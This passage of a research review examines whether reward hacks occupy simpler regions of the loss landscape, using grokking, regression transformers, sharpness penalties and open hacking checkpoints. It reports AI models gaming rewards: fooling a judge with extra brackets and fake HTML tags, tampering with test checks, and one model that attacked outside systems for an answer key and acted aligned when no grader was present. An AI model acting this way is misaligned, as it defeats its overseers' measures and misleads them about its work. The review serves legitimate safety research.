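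The extra variation could arise partly because goal-seeking agents differ in how they handle the corner. Some may use the same method wherever the cheese is. Others may keep the old habit of moving up and left and override it only when the cheese is not in the corner. On corner levels, agents of the second kind would hardly need the newer skill of finding cheese elsewhere, so their estimates could be close to those of corner-seeking agents. If so, better sampling would remove only part of the variation, and the rest would reflect real differences between agents.

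The pairs are not perfectly matched, because the goal-seeking checkpoints come from later in the same runs. All the agents had trained on levels with the cheese in other places, which is why they learned to seek it. The measurement shows that corner-seeking has the lower coefficient under a reward that cannot distinguish the two policies, but it does not show how often training on that reward would produce each policy.

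Elliott and colleagues report that agents trained only on corner levels learn to seek the corner, as in the earlier maze study. This result fits a preference for the lower coefficient, but it also has a simpler explanation. The agent may learn to head for the corner first because that takes the fewest changes to the untrained agent, and once it does so perfectly, it can't earn more reward by learning anything else.

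## Supervised models with two competing solutions: does training end at the lower coefficient?

The gridworld agents differed in their LLC estimates, but that study could not show whether such a difference affects where training ends. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known correct answers. This allows simpler tests, because some tasks have two well-understood solutions that both fit the training data. When both fit almost perfectly, small networks tended to end at the one with the lower LLC estimate, though a penalty on large weights may explain this. When the more complex solution fitted better, small transformers moved to it after a delay. None of the studies below used the estimate to forecast an outcome.

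### Grokking

In grokking, a network first fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, and only much later starts to get new ones right. The usual explanation is that the network moves from a memorising solution, which stores the training answers, to a generalising one, which computes them. Both solutions fit the training data, so grokking resembles a choice between a hack and an honest solution that earn equal reward.

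In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 53, so that 50 + 10 gives 7. They trained the networks on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Each network had one layer of 1,024 hidden units, which square their input. A typical run lasted 100,000 passes through the training data, or about 900,000 gradient steps.

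Across 100 random seeds, training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low for a long time. The LLC estimate, which used only the training pairs, peaked before the networks generalised and fell as held-out accuracy rose. In an earlier informal experiment on another small grokking network, the estimate on training data also closely followed the test loss.

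When the solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula predicts the end point but not the delay, since the amount of data never changed. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC only to rank the solutions and attribute the timing to the optimiser.

However, the two solutions may not have had equal loss, because training also penalised large weights (weight decay). *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that in its own grokking runs, the norm of the weights shrank steadily between memorisation and generalisation, to a median of 0.42 times its earlier value, which would reduce a penalty on the squared norm by 82%. In those runs, the time to generalise scaled as the weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling the weight decay shortened that time by about 36%. Grokking networks may simply be reducing their total loss, including the penalty, and the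 LLC estimate may fall as a by-product.

Such a by-product is plausible because, in a network without normalisation layers, smaller weights usually make the loss less curved. With Cullen and colleagues' settings, the sampler undercounts directions in which the second derivative of the loss is below about 0.17. In the informal experiment, the weight norm followed nearly the same curve as the LLC estimate. Cullen and colleagues also tracked the total curvature of the loss, which rose and fell with the estimate until the networks had generalised. After that, the estimate kept falling while the total curvature rose. Total curvature alone therefore cannot explain the late fall, but it could explain the fall during the transition.

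The optimiser can also matter a great deal. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) compares two solutions to a grokked task, one from plain gradient descent without weight decay and one from AdamW, a common optimiser that includes it. When the sampler varied only one block of the network, the two estimates differed thirtyfold. Reward-hacking and honest checkpoints should therefore be trained with the same optimiser and weight decay, or the difference between their estimates may have nothing to do with hacking.

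### Whether the formulas give the same order

Cullen and colleagues also derived coefficients for both solutions. For the generalising solution, each hidden unit has 106 input weights and 53 output weights. One combination of these has no effect, because doubling a unit's input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the function unchanged. The remaining 158 directions contribute ½ each, so the formula is

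λ = 79 × (number of distinct hidden units in use)

For the memorising solution, the paper assumes that training changes only the output weights and leaves the input weights at their random starting values. This gives a coefficient between 2,783 and 27,136. If the generalising solution uses all 1,024 hidden units, its coefficient is 80,896. The formulas then make the generalising solution more complex than the memorising one, which is the opposite of what the paper claims.

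The claimed order can still be correct. Cullen and colleagues describe their formula as a reference value and note that a trained network may use fewer distinct units. If it uses fewer than about 344, the generalising coefficient falls below the upper limit for memorising. Freezing the input weights can also make the memorising coefficient too low, but never too high. However, the final estimates grew in proportion to network width, so the number of units in use would have to grow with width while staying below about a third of the total. Counting the distinct units in the trained networks would test this. Until then, the evidence for the order comes from the measured curves, not the formulas.

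A memorising solution need not have the higher coefficient. Lakkapragada mentions an unpublished test on a sine-wave task, in which a wide network that memorised had a lower estimated coefficient than a small model that generalised. The two models had different architectures, so their solutions could not have competed in a single training run, but the result is a reason not to assume a high coefficient from memorisation alone.

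### Predicting when the transition happens

Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. In chemistry's Arrhenius law, the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on an energy. By analogy, he hypothesised that the logarithm of the time between memorising and generalising is a linear function of the change in free energy.

He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The fitted line had the slope he expected but a low R², so the change in free energy explained little of the variation in time. It is also unclear whether larger drops in free energy took more time or less, because that depends on which sign he plotted. He defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, but then describes it as negative, which would mean that free energy rose. In a second test, on 60 superposition networks of the kind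 Chen and colleagues studied, the slope reversed when he changed his method for detecting transitions, and he calls that result inconclusive.

The weak relationship is unsurprising, because under the Arrhenius law the rate of moving from one state to another depends on the height of the barrier between them, not on the difference between the two states. A ball in a high valley can stay there indefinitely if the ridge around it is tall enough. Lakkapragada did not measure barriers and lists them as future work.

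He also estimated the LLC only for the 168 networks that grokked, so his results can't show whether estimates taken soon after memorising differ between these networks and the other 332. If they did, the LLC would have some value for predicting grokking. Cullen and colleagues come closer, since their estimate peaks before generalisation begins, but they do not test whether the peak predicts it. They find that higher learning rates go with lower peaks and less severe grokking, measured as the average gap between training and held-out accuracy. This measure is flawed because it assigns zero to any run that ends below 95% held-out accuracy, so a network that never generalises scores the same as one that generalises at once.

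Work on the dynamics of gradient descent suggests why training may not end at the solution with the lower coefficient. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that the optimiser moves among competing valleys early in training, but does so less often as the landscape flattens and the minibatch noise shrinks. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) adds that the solutions gradient descent finds differ from the Bayesian posterior because it cannot reasonably reach some regions. In its account, regions with a low coefficient slow the optimiser down and trap it. Training could then favour simpler solutions among those it encounters early, yet stay at a complex one if it settles there first.

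### When the more complex solution fits better

In the in-context regression study by Carroll and colleagues, a general solution appears first and a specialised one replaces it. Each prompt contains up to 16 examples, each pairing eight input numbers with an output. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the eight hidden weights stay the same throughout the prompt. The transformer must predict each output from the examples before it. Each set of hidden weights is called a "task". The researchers trained models on between one and 32,768 different tasks, and trained a further model on a fresh task in every prompt.

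The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden weights from the examples in the prompt and works for any task. The specialised solution memorises the training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The specialised solution has the lower training loss for any finite number of training tasks, though the gap shrinks as that number grows. It does worse on new tasks.

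With 16 to 128 tasks, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their loss on new tasks fell and later rose. The table shows when that loss was lowest in runs of 150,000 steps.

| Training tasks | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Specialised |
| 32 | 3,180 | Specialised |
| 64 | 9,200 | Specialised |
| 128 | 14,700 | Specialised |
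| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | General |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | General |

Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes during training. With very few tasks, the specialised solution should have both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, so training should go straight to it. With more tasks, it still has the lower loss but a higher coefficient, so training should reach ridge regression first and switch later. With many tasks, its advantage in loss is so small that training should not switch to it before the run ends.

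The LLC estimates for the finished models broadly agree. For specialised models, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where training began to detour through ridge regression. The models that took this detour therefore ended at the higher coefficient. Training moved them from a simpler solution to a more complex one with lower loss, as the free energy formula allows.

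The coefficient does not explain the timing, though. Above 32 tasks, the estimate for specialised models stopped rising, yet the step with the lowest loss on new tasks came more than four times later with 128 tasks than with 32. If this explanation is right, the later switch must come mostly from the shrinking difference in loss. Carroll and colleagues suspect the plateau means the models only partly achieve the specialised solution.

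Estimates taken during training give mixed support. With a moderate number of tasks, the estimate spiked at about the time the model left ridge regression, as it should if the new solution is more complex. With somewhat more tasks, the spike was weaker or absent. Carroll and colleagues point out that the estimate fell in all the models late in training, which may have hidden the spike. They also seem to have measured each model on its own training tasks. If so, the coefficients of the two solutions come from different losses.

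Bayesian theory also predicts that every model with enough data and capacity will eventually specialise. But models with 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression. The network may be too small to memorise so many tasks accurately, it may need more training, or parts of it may become hard to change. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion, and they cannot measure the coefficient of a specialised solution that training never reaches. This seriously limits prediction, because forecasting requires knowing a solution's coefficient before the model has found it.

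### Stages in which the estimate rises or falls

Most models have no pair of known solutions to compare. Hoogland and colleagues instead tracked the LLC estimate through training and split each run into stages wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

Their small language model first learned which token tends to follow another, and then common longer sequences. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a repeated pattern by copying what came next the last time. The estimate fell during the first 2,000 of those steps, while the attention heads that look back at the previous token were developing. Five runs with different seeds all showed the same first four stages.

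Their regression transformer, which saw a fresh task in every prompt, had two long stages of decline:

| Steps | LLC estimate | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | Rises | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to use the examples |
| 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | Falls | Continues to get worse on such inputs |

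During the declines in the estimate, many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero, so large parts of the network stopped affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the decline. Performance on typical prompts kept improving, so the model was not just moving between solutions of equal loss. They note that theory does not yet fully explain why the estimate declines.

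A falling estimate accompanied better performance on new examples in grokking, but worse performance on unusual examples here. A fall during reinforcement learning would therefore not show whether a model was becoming more honest or losing a skill that its training rarely tests. The method also identifies stage boundaries after the fact, from the smoothed curve of a finished run.

### From labels to rewards

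The regression transformers are the closest supervised parallel to a hack that gets more reward than the honest solution but is more complex. They suggest that such a run could look honest for thousands of steps and then switch to the hack, so a behavioural test early in training could miss it. Grokking suggests that when rewards are equal, training may instead stay for a long time at whichever solution it finds first, even if the other has a lower coefficient.

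The link between the LLC and test performance doesn't extend to honesty. In grokking, the held-out examples have correct labels, so a network that has only memorised does badly on them. A reward hack in reinforcement learning goes undetected on new episodes when the same flawed reward scores them. The boat that circles for points, for example, may score just as well in the next race. A hack can therefore be the solution that generalises, and a low coefficient would be evidence that it will keep earning proxy reward, not that it does the intended task.

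Labels also push training more steadily towards the better-fitting solution than rewards do. The loss on every batch of regression prompts measures how far the transformer's predictions are from the correct outputs, whichever solution it is using. A reward scores only the actions that the policy tries, so once a policy hacks in nearly every episode, it rarely attempts the intended task and the reward provides little information about how to improve at it.

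Grokking and language-model training may also differ in what moves a model between solutions of equal score. In grokking, a plausible cause is weight decay, which favours small weights. In language-model training, some algorithms compare the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, and this comparison produces no gradient if all the answers earn full reward. The remaining influence may be a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, which favours the solution closer to that model. That solution could have the higher coefficient.

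## Other geometric measurements of reward-hacking solutions: sharpness and connecting paths

Several studies have examined the geometry of actual reward hacks without estimating the LLC. Two associate hacking with sharp regions, where a small change causes a large drop in reward. A solution can be both sharp and simple, so this finding is compatible with the argument that hacks are simple and therefore have low coefficients. In another study, small steps designed to keep the proxy reward constant led from honest policies to hacks. A hack and an honest solution may therefore belong to one connected region.

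### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. To steer language models away from such peaks, they train the models to maximise the reward minus a multiple of the gradient's squared length. At each update, they compute the gradient at the current parameters and again a small step along it, then use the difference to find the direction that shortens the gradient.

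Their theoretical argument has three steps:

1. The penalty favours peaks that are flat in parameter space, so that small changes to the parameters cost little proxy reward.
2. At a flat peak, the policy rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, every such pair reveals an error in the proxy.

For the last step, they measure the proxy's error by how badly it predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Let P be the probability that two answers from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and K is larger than Lδ, then

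excess error ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess error is at least 0.013.

This is a lower bound, so reducing P removes one source of error but does not guarantee an accurate proxy. The second step also assumes that actions vary continuously, with Gaussian noise around a mean, and that the proxy is smooth. But language models choose discrete tokens, and in mathematics two nearly identical answers can differ in correctness. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and rely on experiments to address them.

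The table compares their method against no regularisation and against the usual KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model. The figures are percentages on the intended task. AlpacaFarm measures how often a model's responses beat reference responses, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
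|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The benefit is largest with the language-model judge, which is also where hacking is clearest. Without regularisation, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. These results are good evidence that the penalty reduces hacking, at least for models of this size, but weaker evidence about geometry, because the penalty could work partly by limiting how fast the policy changes.

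### Sharpness during training and at the end of it

In the smaller model's run with the judge, the gradient norm increased as hacking began, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the finished hack is sharp. In plain gradient ascent, each step raises the expected reward by roughly the step size times the squared gradient norm, so a sudden rise in proxy reward comes with a large gradient, whatever the shape of the peak it leads to. At the peak itself, the gradient is zero whether the peak is sharp or flat.

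Another of their experiments shows the same pattern using reference resets, which periodically replace the starting model in the KL penalty with the current policy. After each reset, the gradient norm was large while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's error all fell. To measure sharpness, Ackermann and colleagues randomly perturbed the policy's parameters 32 times and took the largest drop in proxy reward. This is much closer to what the LLC sampler does, but they followed one policy through training and did not compare a settled reward-hacking solution with a settled honest one.

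*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also measures movement during training, by comparing the main direction of the parameter updates at checkpoints 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a run without hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. The update direction therefore changed more in the hacking run, but this comparison does not measure the volume around the point where training ends.

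### Sharpness in images and in parameters

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, studied models that generate images, trained to maximise the score of a reward model. They define sharpness as the drop in that score after the worst small change to the image:

S = average of [r(x) − lowest r(x + e) over small changes e]

Here x is a generated image and r is the reward model. During the training of one image generator, higher sharpness was correlated with lower scores from two other preference models, which stood in for human judgement (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Sharpness and the scores were both changing as training went on, so a shared trend could account for much of this relationship.

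Their remedy replaces the reward with an approximation of its lowest nearby value. They vary the image, the generator's parameters, or both, and report that each version helps and the combination helps most. On one benchmark, the remedy raised the score of a training method called AlignProp from 24.93 to 32.02 on the training reward, and from 0.032 to 0.528 on one of the other preference models. Since the training reward rose too, some of the gain may come from better optimisation rather than less hacking. Their human study had only 17 raters, and they treat it as supporting evidence.

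Sharpness in the image depends only on the reward model and the images it scores. Two generators that produce the same images therefore have the same sharpness, but they can have different LLCs.

A model with a sharper reward can have a lower learning coefficient, λ. For example, suppose one model outputs the single number *a*·*b*, and its loss is 100 times the square of that output. Another model outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its loss is the sum of their squares. The first loss is 100 times as sensitive to changes in the output, but the factor of 100 does not affect λ, which at the origin is 1/2 for the first model and 1 for the second.

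Kim and Sim's results therefore suggest that some hacks exploit places where a reward model is too sensitive. They do not show whether the generator's parameters have more or less room to vary around a hack.

### A walk from honest policies to hacks

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, developed a method for finding different solutions near a trained network. It moves the parameters along directions in which some chosen quantity, such as the network's outputs or its reward, has almost no curvature. Each round has up to four steps:

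1. Use the Hessian to identify the directions in which the chosen quantity hardly changes.
2. Take a small step along those directions, towards some goal such as different behaviour.
3. Take a few ordinary gradient steps to restore the chosen quantity, because flat directions are only approximately flat.
4. If the landscape has changed too much, recompute the Hessian at the new position.

To choose the step, the method multiplies the component of the goal's gradient along each direction by 1/(1 + h/μ), where h is the curvature in that direction and μ is a threshold. Components with h far below μ barely change, and those with h far above it shrink to almost zero. The walk therefore depends mostly on low-curvature directions, which contribute least to an LLC estimate.

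One test used the boat race from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments for studying unsafe behaviour. In the standard layout, the track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and every second square has an arrow pointing clockwise. The proxy reward subtracts 1 point for each move and adds 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. The intended return adds 1 for each clockwise move and subtracts 1 for each anticlockwise move. A boat can hack the proxy by stepping off an arrow square and back onto it.

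Huang and colleagues trained ten policies on the intended return, and all ten learned to circle the track. They then took 120 steps from each policy, trying to keep the proxy return constant while making the actions as different as possible from the original ones. The three policies that changed most ended up hacking, and their net clockwise progress fell to zero.

Huang and colleagues plot the proxy return along the walks and describe the resulting policies as matched in reward. Under the rules, a boat following an ideal honest policy alternates between entering an arrow square, for a net +2, and leaving it, for −1. An ideal hacking policy produces the same sequence of rewards. Each policy earns 100 over the 200 moves of an episode, which is the maximum because no two arrow squares are adjacent.

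A path of exactly equal reward connects them. Suppose the boat continues clockwise from each arrow square with probability p and otherwise steps back. Either way it lands on a corner, and its next clockwise move enters an arrow square.

| Probability of continuing, p | Proxy return | Expected intended return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 100 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 50 |
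| 0 (hack) | 100 | 0 |

(These figures are calculations from the reward rules, for a boat that starts on a corner and makes no wasted moves.)

The walks show that hacks can lie close to honest policies, but not that ordinary training would move from one to the other, because the search deliberately looked for different behaviour. Huang and colleagues report that a policy trained only on the proxy finds the exploit without such a search. The honest and hacking solutions earn the same proxy return, so that return cannot explain why training ends at the hack. A lower learning coefficient for the hack could explain it, but so could exploration, because a random policy is much more likely to step back and forth than to complete a lap. Once the policy hacks perfectly, it cannot earn a higher proxy return.

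### What a connecting path means for the LLC

A hack and an honest solution do not always lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, though comparisons between them often assume that they do. The boat race is a counterexample, and a theorem suggests that the assumption fails more widely. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, under certain conditions, the policies that earn at least a given return form a connected set, so any two of them can be joined by a path on which the return never falls below that level.

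For policies that store a separate set of probabilities for each state, they construct the path explicitly. Let π₁ be the hack and π₂ the honest policy, and let μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) be the shares of time that each spends in state s. The policy a fraction α of the way from the honest policy to the hack is

π_α(a | s) = [α · μ₁(s) · π₁(a | s) + (1 − α) · μ₂(s) · π₂(a | s)] / [α · μ₁(s) + (1 − α) · μ₂(s)]

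Its time in each state is the same mixture of the two policies' times, so its average reward is

R(π_α) = α · R(π₁) + (1 − α) · R(π₂)

This holds for every reward function. If the hack and the honest policy earn the same proxy reward, the proxy reward stays constant along the path while the intended reward falls steadily. If the hack earns more, the proxy reward rises as soon as the policy leaves the honest end, so the honest policy is not at a local minimum of proxy regret and its LLC under the proxy is undefined.

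Zeng and colleagues extend the connectedness result to some neural networks, but only under strict conditions. The first layer must have at least twice as many units as there are states, later layers must become narrower, and the activation function must be invertible, which rules out ordinary ReLU units. Every policy must also keep visiting every state. A language model has far too many states to meet the width condition, since each partial text counts as one. The theorem doesn't cover even the boat race, because a perfect hack visits only two squares. It therefore makes it plausible that solutions are connected in large models, but does not prove it.

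The coefficient can still vary within a connected set. In a simplified boat race, let a² be the probability of continuing past the first arrow square. Six squares lie beyond it. Give each one a parameter bᵢ, with bᵢ² as the probability of a wasted move there. If we leave out the two squares that both policies need, the proxy regret near the best policies behaves roughly like

a² · (b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

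At the honest end, *a* = 1 and the other six parameters must be close to zero, so λ = 3. The same is true for every *a* above zero. At the hack, *a* = 0 and the boat never reaches the six squares, so their parameters can take any value and λ = 1/2. The hack has the lower coefficient although no barrier separates it from the honest policy. A real network shares weights between squares, so the difference between its two coefficients could be smaller. Huang and colleagues did not estimate the LLC.

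Connectedness also affects how to estimate and use the coefficients. The free energy formula compares regions, so using it requires deciding where the honest region ends. This is difficult for solutions in between, such as a boat that continues past arrow squares half the time. At large n, the lowest coefficient among the best solutions in a region dominates its free energy, so an "honest" region that extends as far as the hack would appear as simple as the hack.

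Similarly, a sampling chain that starts at the honest policy could drift into hacking without any rise in proxy regret. The estimate would then reflect a mixture of honest and hacking policies. Testing the behaviour of some sampled parameter settings would reveal this.

A connecting path also makes it easier for training to move from one solution to another. In the superposition networks that Chen and colleagues studied, distance or a barrier may have stopped gradient descent from switching solutions. A plateau of equal reward has no barrier, so noise in the updates could gradually move an honest policy towards a hack if hacks occupy more volume.

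### Why a hack can be both sharp and simple

The sharpness studies and the simplicity argument concern different quantities. Kim and Sim's correlations involve changes to the image. Ackermann and colleagues' random perturbations change the policy's parameters, as the LLC sampler does, and lower the same proxy reward. Even with these perturbations, a sharper solution can have a lower coefficient, because sharpness depends on how steeply the reward falls, while the coefficient depends mainly on how many parameter directions affect the reward.

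Suppose a hack depends on two parameters, and an error of *a* in either one adds 100a² to the loss. An honest solution depends on twenty, and an error of *a* in any of them adds only a². The other parameters don't affect the loss. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter raises the loss by an average of 0.02 for the hack and 0.002 for the honest solution. By this measure the hack is ten times as sharp, but its local learning coefficient is 1 and the honest solution's is 10.

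The difference arises because uniform noise moves every parameter equally, so the few steep directions dominate the result, whereas each adds only about 1/2 to an LLC estimate. Ackermann and colleagues take the largest of 32 drops, which also gives most weight to steep directions. If settled hacks were sharper than honest solutions by their measure, we still wouldn't know which had the lower coefficient.

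Some indirect evidence supports the simplicity argument. Huang and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers of different widths on tasks with between 7 and 100 classes. Classifiers with more classes had a smaller fraction of flat directions and higher curvature along their walks. If a hack is an easier task than the intended one, it should leave more directions flat. But all these classifiers did their intended task, and curvature alone does not determine λ.

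How well the sharpness argument fits also depends on the kind of flaw in the reward. It fits well when the reward is too sensitive to irrelevant details, as with the judge that gave high scores for extra brackets. The checker that reads only two of twelve digits has the opposite flaw, because it misses errors that matter. The boat race is similar, because its proxy doesn't distinguish going forward from stepping back.

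Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour peaks that are flat but wrong, and so might even cause hacking. They say they know of no proxy rewards with such peaks, but the two-digit checker and the boat race both seem to be examples. In both, perfect hacks and perfect honest solutions have zero gradient, so a gradient penalty does not favour the honest solutions over the hacks.

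## Language models trained to hack: available checkpoints, and what a coefficient comparison would need

There appear to be no published LLC estimates for language models trained to hack, or for any language model after reinforcement learning. The models needed for such estimates exist, because several groups have trained open language models to hack, and some of these groups also trained honest counterparts.

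### Models that already hack

The largest public collection of these checkpoints comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models (Olmo 3 7B and 32B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B) on programming-contest problems whose scoring had three loopholes. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them, and all four models learned to hack in most runs. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, and the prompt did not mention them. Both Olmo models then learned to hack with each of two random seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

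Golechha and colleagues released their checkpoints. They also trained baselines with the loopholes closed, which are natural honest models to compare with the hacking ones, though it is unclear whether the release includes these baselines. In the prompted setting, the baselines used a single KL penalty strength, so they match only the hacking runs that used the same strength. Most of the hacking checkpoints come from just after hacking peaked, so they may not have settled. Behavior also varied with the seed, as two hacking Olmo 7B models that differed only in seed framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of cases in one test.

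A starting point that takes less compute is an open coding environment built from medium and hard LeetCode problems, in which a model can tamper with the check on its own code. Its developers trained Qwen 3 4B in it for 200 steps with three seeds. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of answers. Hacking became the dominant behavior within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models hacked on 79% of test problems. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem but also tampered with the check, so a comparison needs a rule for classifying such answers.

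The developers also trained models with the loophole closed, and others with the loophole open but a penalty for every hack. Both kinds almost never hacked. The penalised models are the closer match to the hacking models because they trained in the same environment.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows how much the starting model can matter. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and found that Qwen 3 models trained with reinforcement learning learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for it. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested the models on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Some apparent hacks in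 the reinforcement-learning runs were honest but faulty programs that passed weak tests, and a coefficient comparison would have to exclude these.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B to hack using only reinforcement learning. They released the trained models and some intermediate checkpoints, but their baselines are untrained models, so the hacking models have no honestly trained counterparts. Their best guess is that the models learned a set of specific strategies. This probably constrains more parameters than a single trick that works everywhere, so these hacks may not have especially low coefficients.

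The most realistic example is an Opus-class model that Anthropic researchers trained on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. It learned to hack, and in simulations it attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, which its starting checkpoint never did. But it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. To behave differently when a grader is present, a model may need a way to detect one, which could add to its coefficient. The model's weights do not appear to be public, so outside researchers cannot estimate its coefficient.

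The best existing pair for an LLC comparison is much smaller. In the twelve-digit task of *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Qwen2-0.5B finished training with 99.4% of its answers accepted by the checker but only 2.2% correct. The same starting model reached 97.2% correct when training also used audits, which are true labels for accepted answers. Since the checker accepts every correct answer, both models earn nearly full reward.

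| Work | Models | Hacking after training | Seeds | Honest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Plotted over training, not tabulated | 2 per model (document setting) | Loopholes closed |
| LeetCode environment | Qwen 3 4B | 79% | 3 | Loophole closed, or hacks penalised |
| EleutherAI | Qwen 3 32B, GPT-OSS 20B (fine-tuned) | Under 5% and about 25%, unprompted | Not given | None |
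| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Frequent, no single rate | Not given | None |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | Qwen2-0.5B | About 97% | 5 | Trained with audits |

### How often training samples the hack

These runs also show that a model can end at a hack, or miss it, for reasons unrelated to the coefficient. One reason is exploration, because a hack earns no reward until the model tries it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, such as whether the answer is a hack, the change in its rate over one update is

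ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 for a hack and 0 for any other answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If 1% of answers are hacks and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the covariance is 0.005 and the hack rate rises to 1.5%. If the model gives hacks zero probability, s is always 0 and the hack rate cannot change.

The equation is an exact identity, so it does not explain why ω took the value it did. A low coefficient, a high reward, or a chance run of successful hacks might each be part of the reason.

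At the starting rate of 0.09% in the LeetCode environment, with 256 answers per step, a hack or an attempt appears about once every four steps. Training therefore has many chances to reinforce hacking, whereas a one-in-a-million exploit would probably never appear in such a run.

The GPT-OSS runs of Golechha and colleagues suggest the same thing. Models trained on the synthetic documents learned to hack only when the prompt also described the loopholes. The reward was the same in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that the description led the models to try the hacks. It could also have made the hacks simpler, because a model that reads about an exploit in the prompt has less to store in its weights.

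### How reliably the hack pays, and where training starts

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic prompts that each suggested an answer, and varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%. They used the same underlying problems in every condition and ran three seeds for each. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion on test questions.

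This is not reward hacking, because the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, but it is still a useful comparison. "Copy the suggestion" is the same rule whether the suggestion is correct 10% or 90% of the time, so the rule's simplicity is unlikely to explain why training adopted it only in some conditions. When the suggestion was correct 50% of the time, copying also earned far less reward than doing the arithmetic correctly would have. A small model that often gets the arithmetic wrong may learn to copy because copying earns more reward than its own attempts.

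The starting mix of answers can affect how correctness changes during training, even when hacks and correct answers earn the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows this in a simple simulation where a policy makes one choice per situation. Correctness rose when 10% of the initially accepted choices were hacks, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

The paper derives the rate at which the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer grow:

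rate = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

Here p is the share of answers the checker accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The vectors s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive when moving from rejected towards correct answers also favours hacks over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so training can favour hacks more as they become more common. The formula depends on gradients at the current policy, not on the volume around the solution where training ends.

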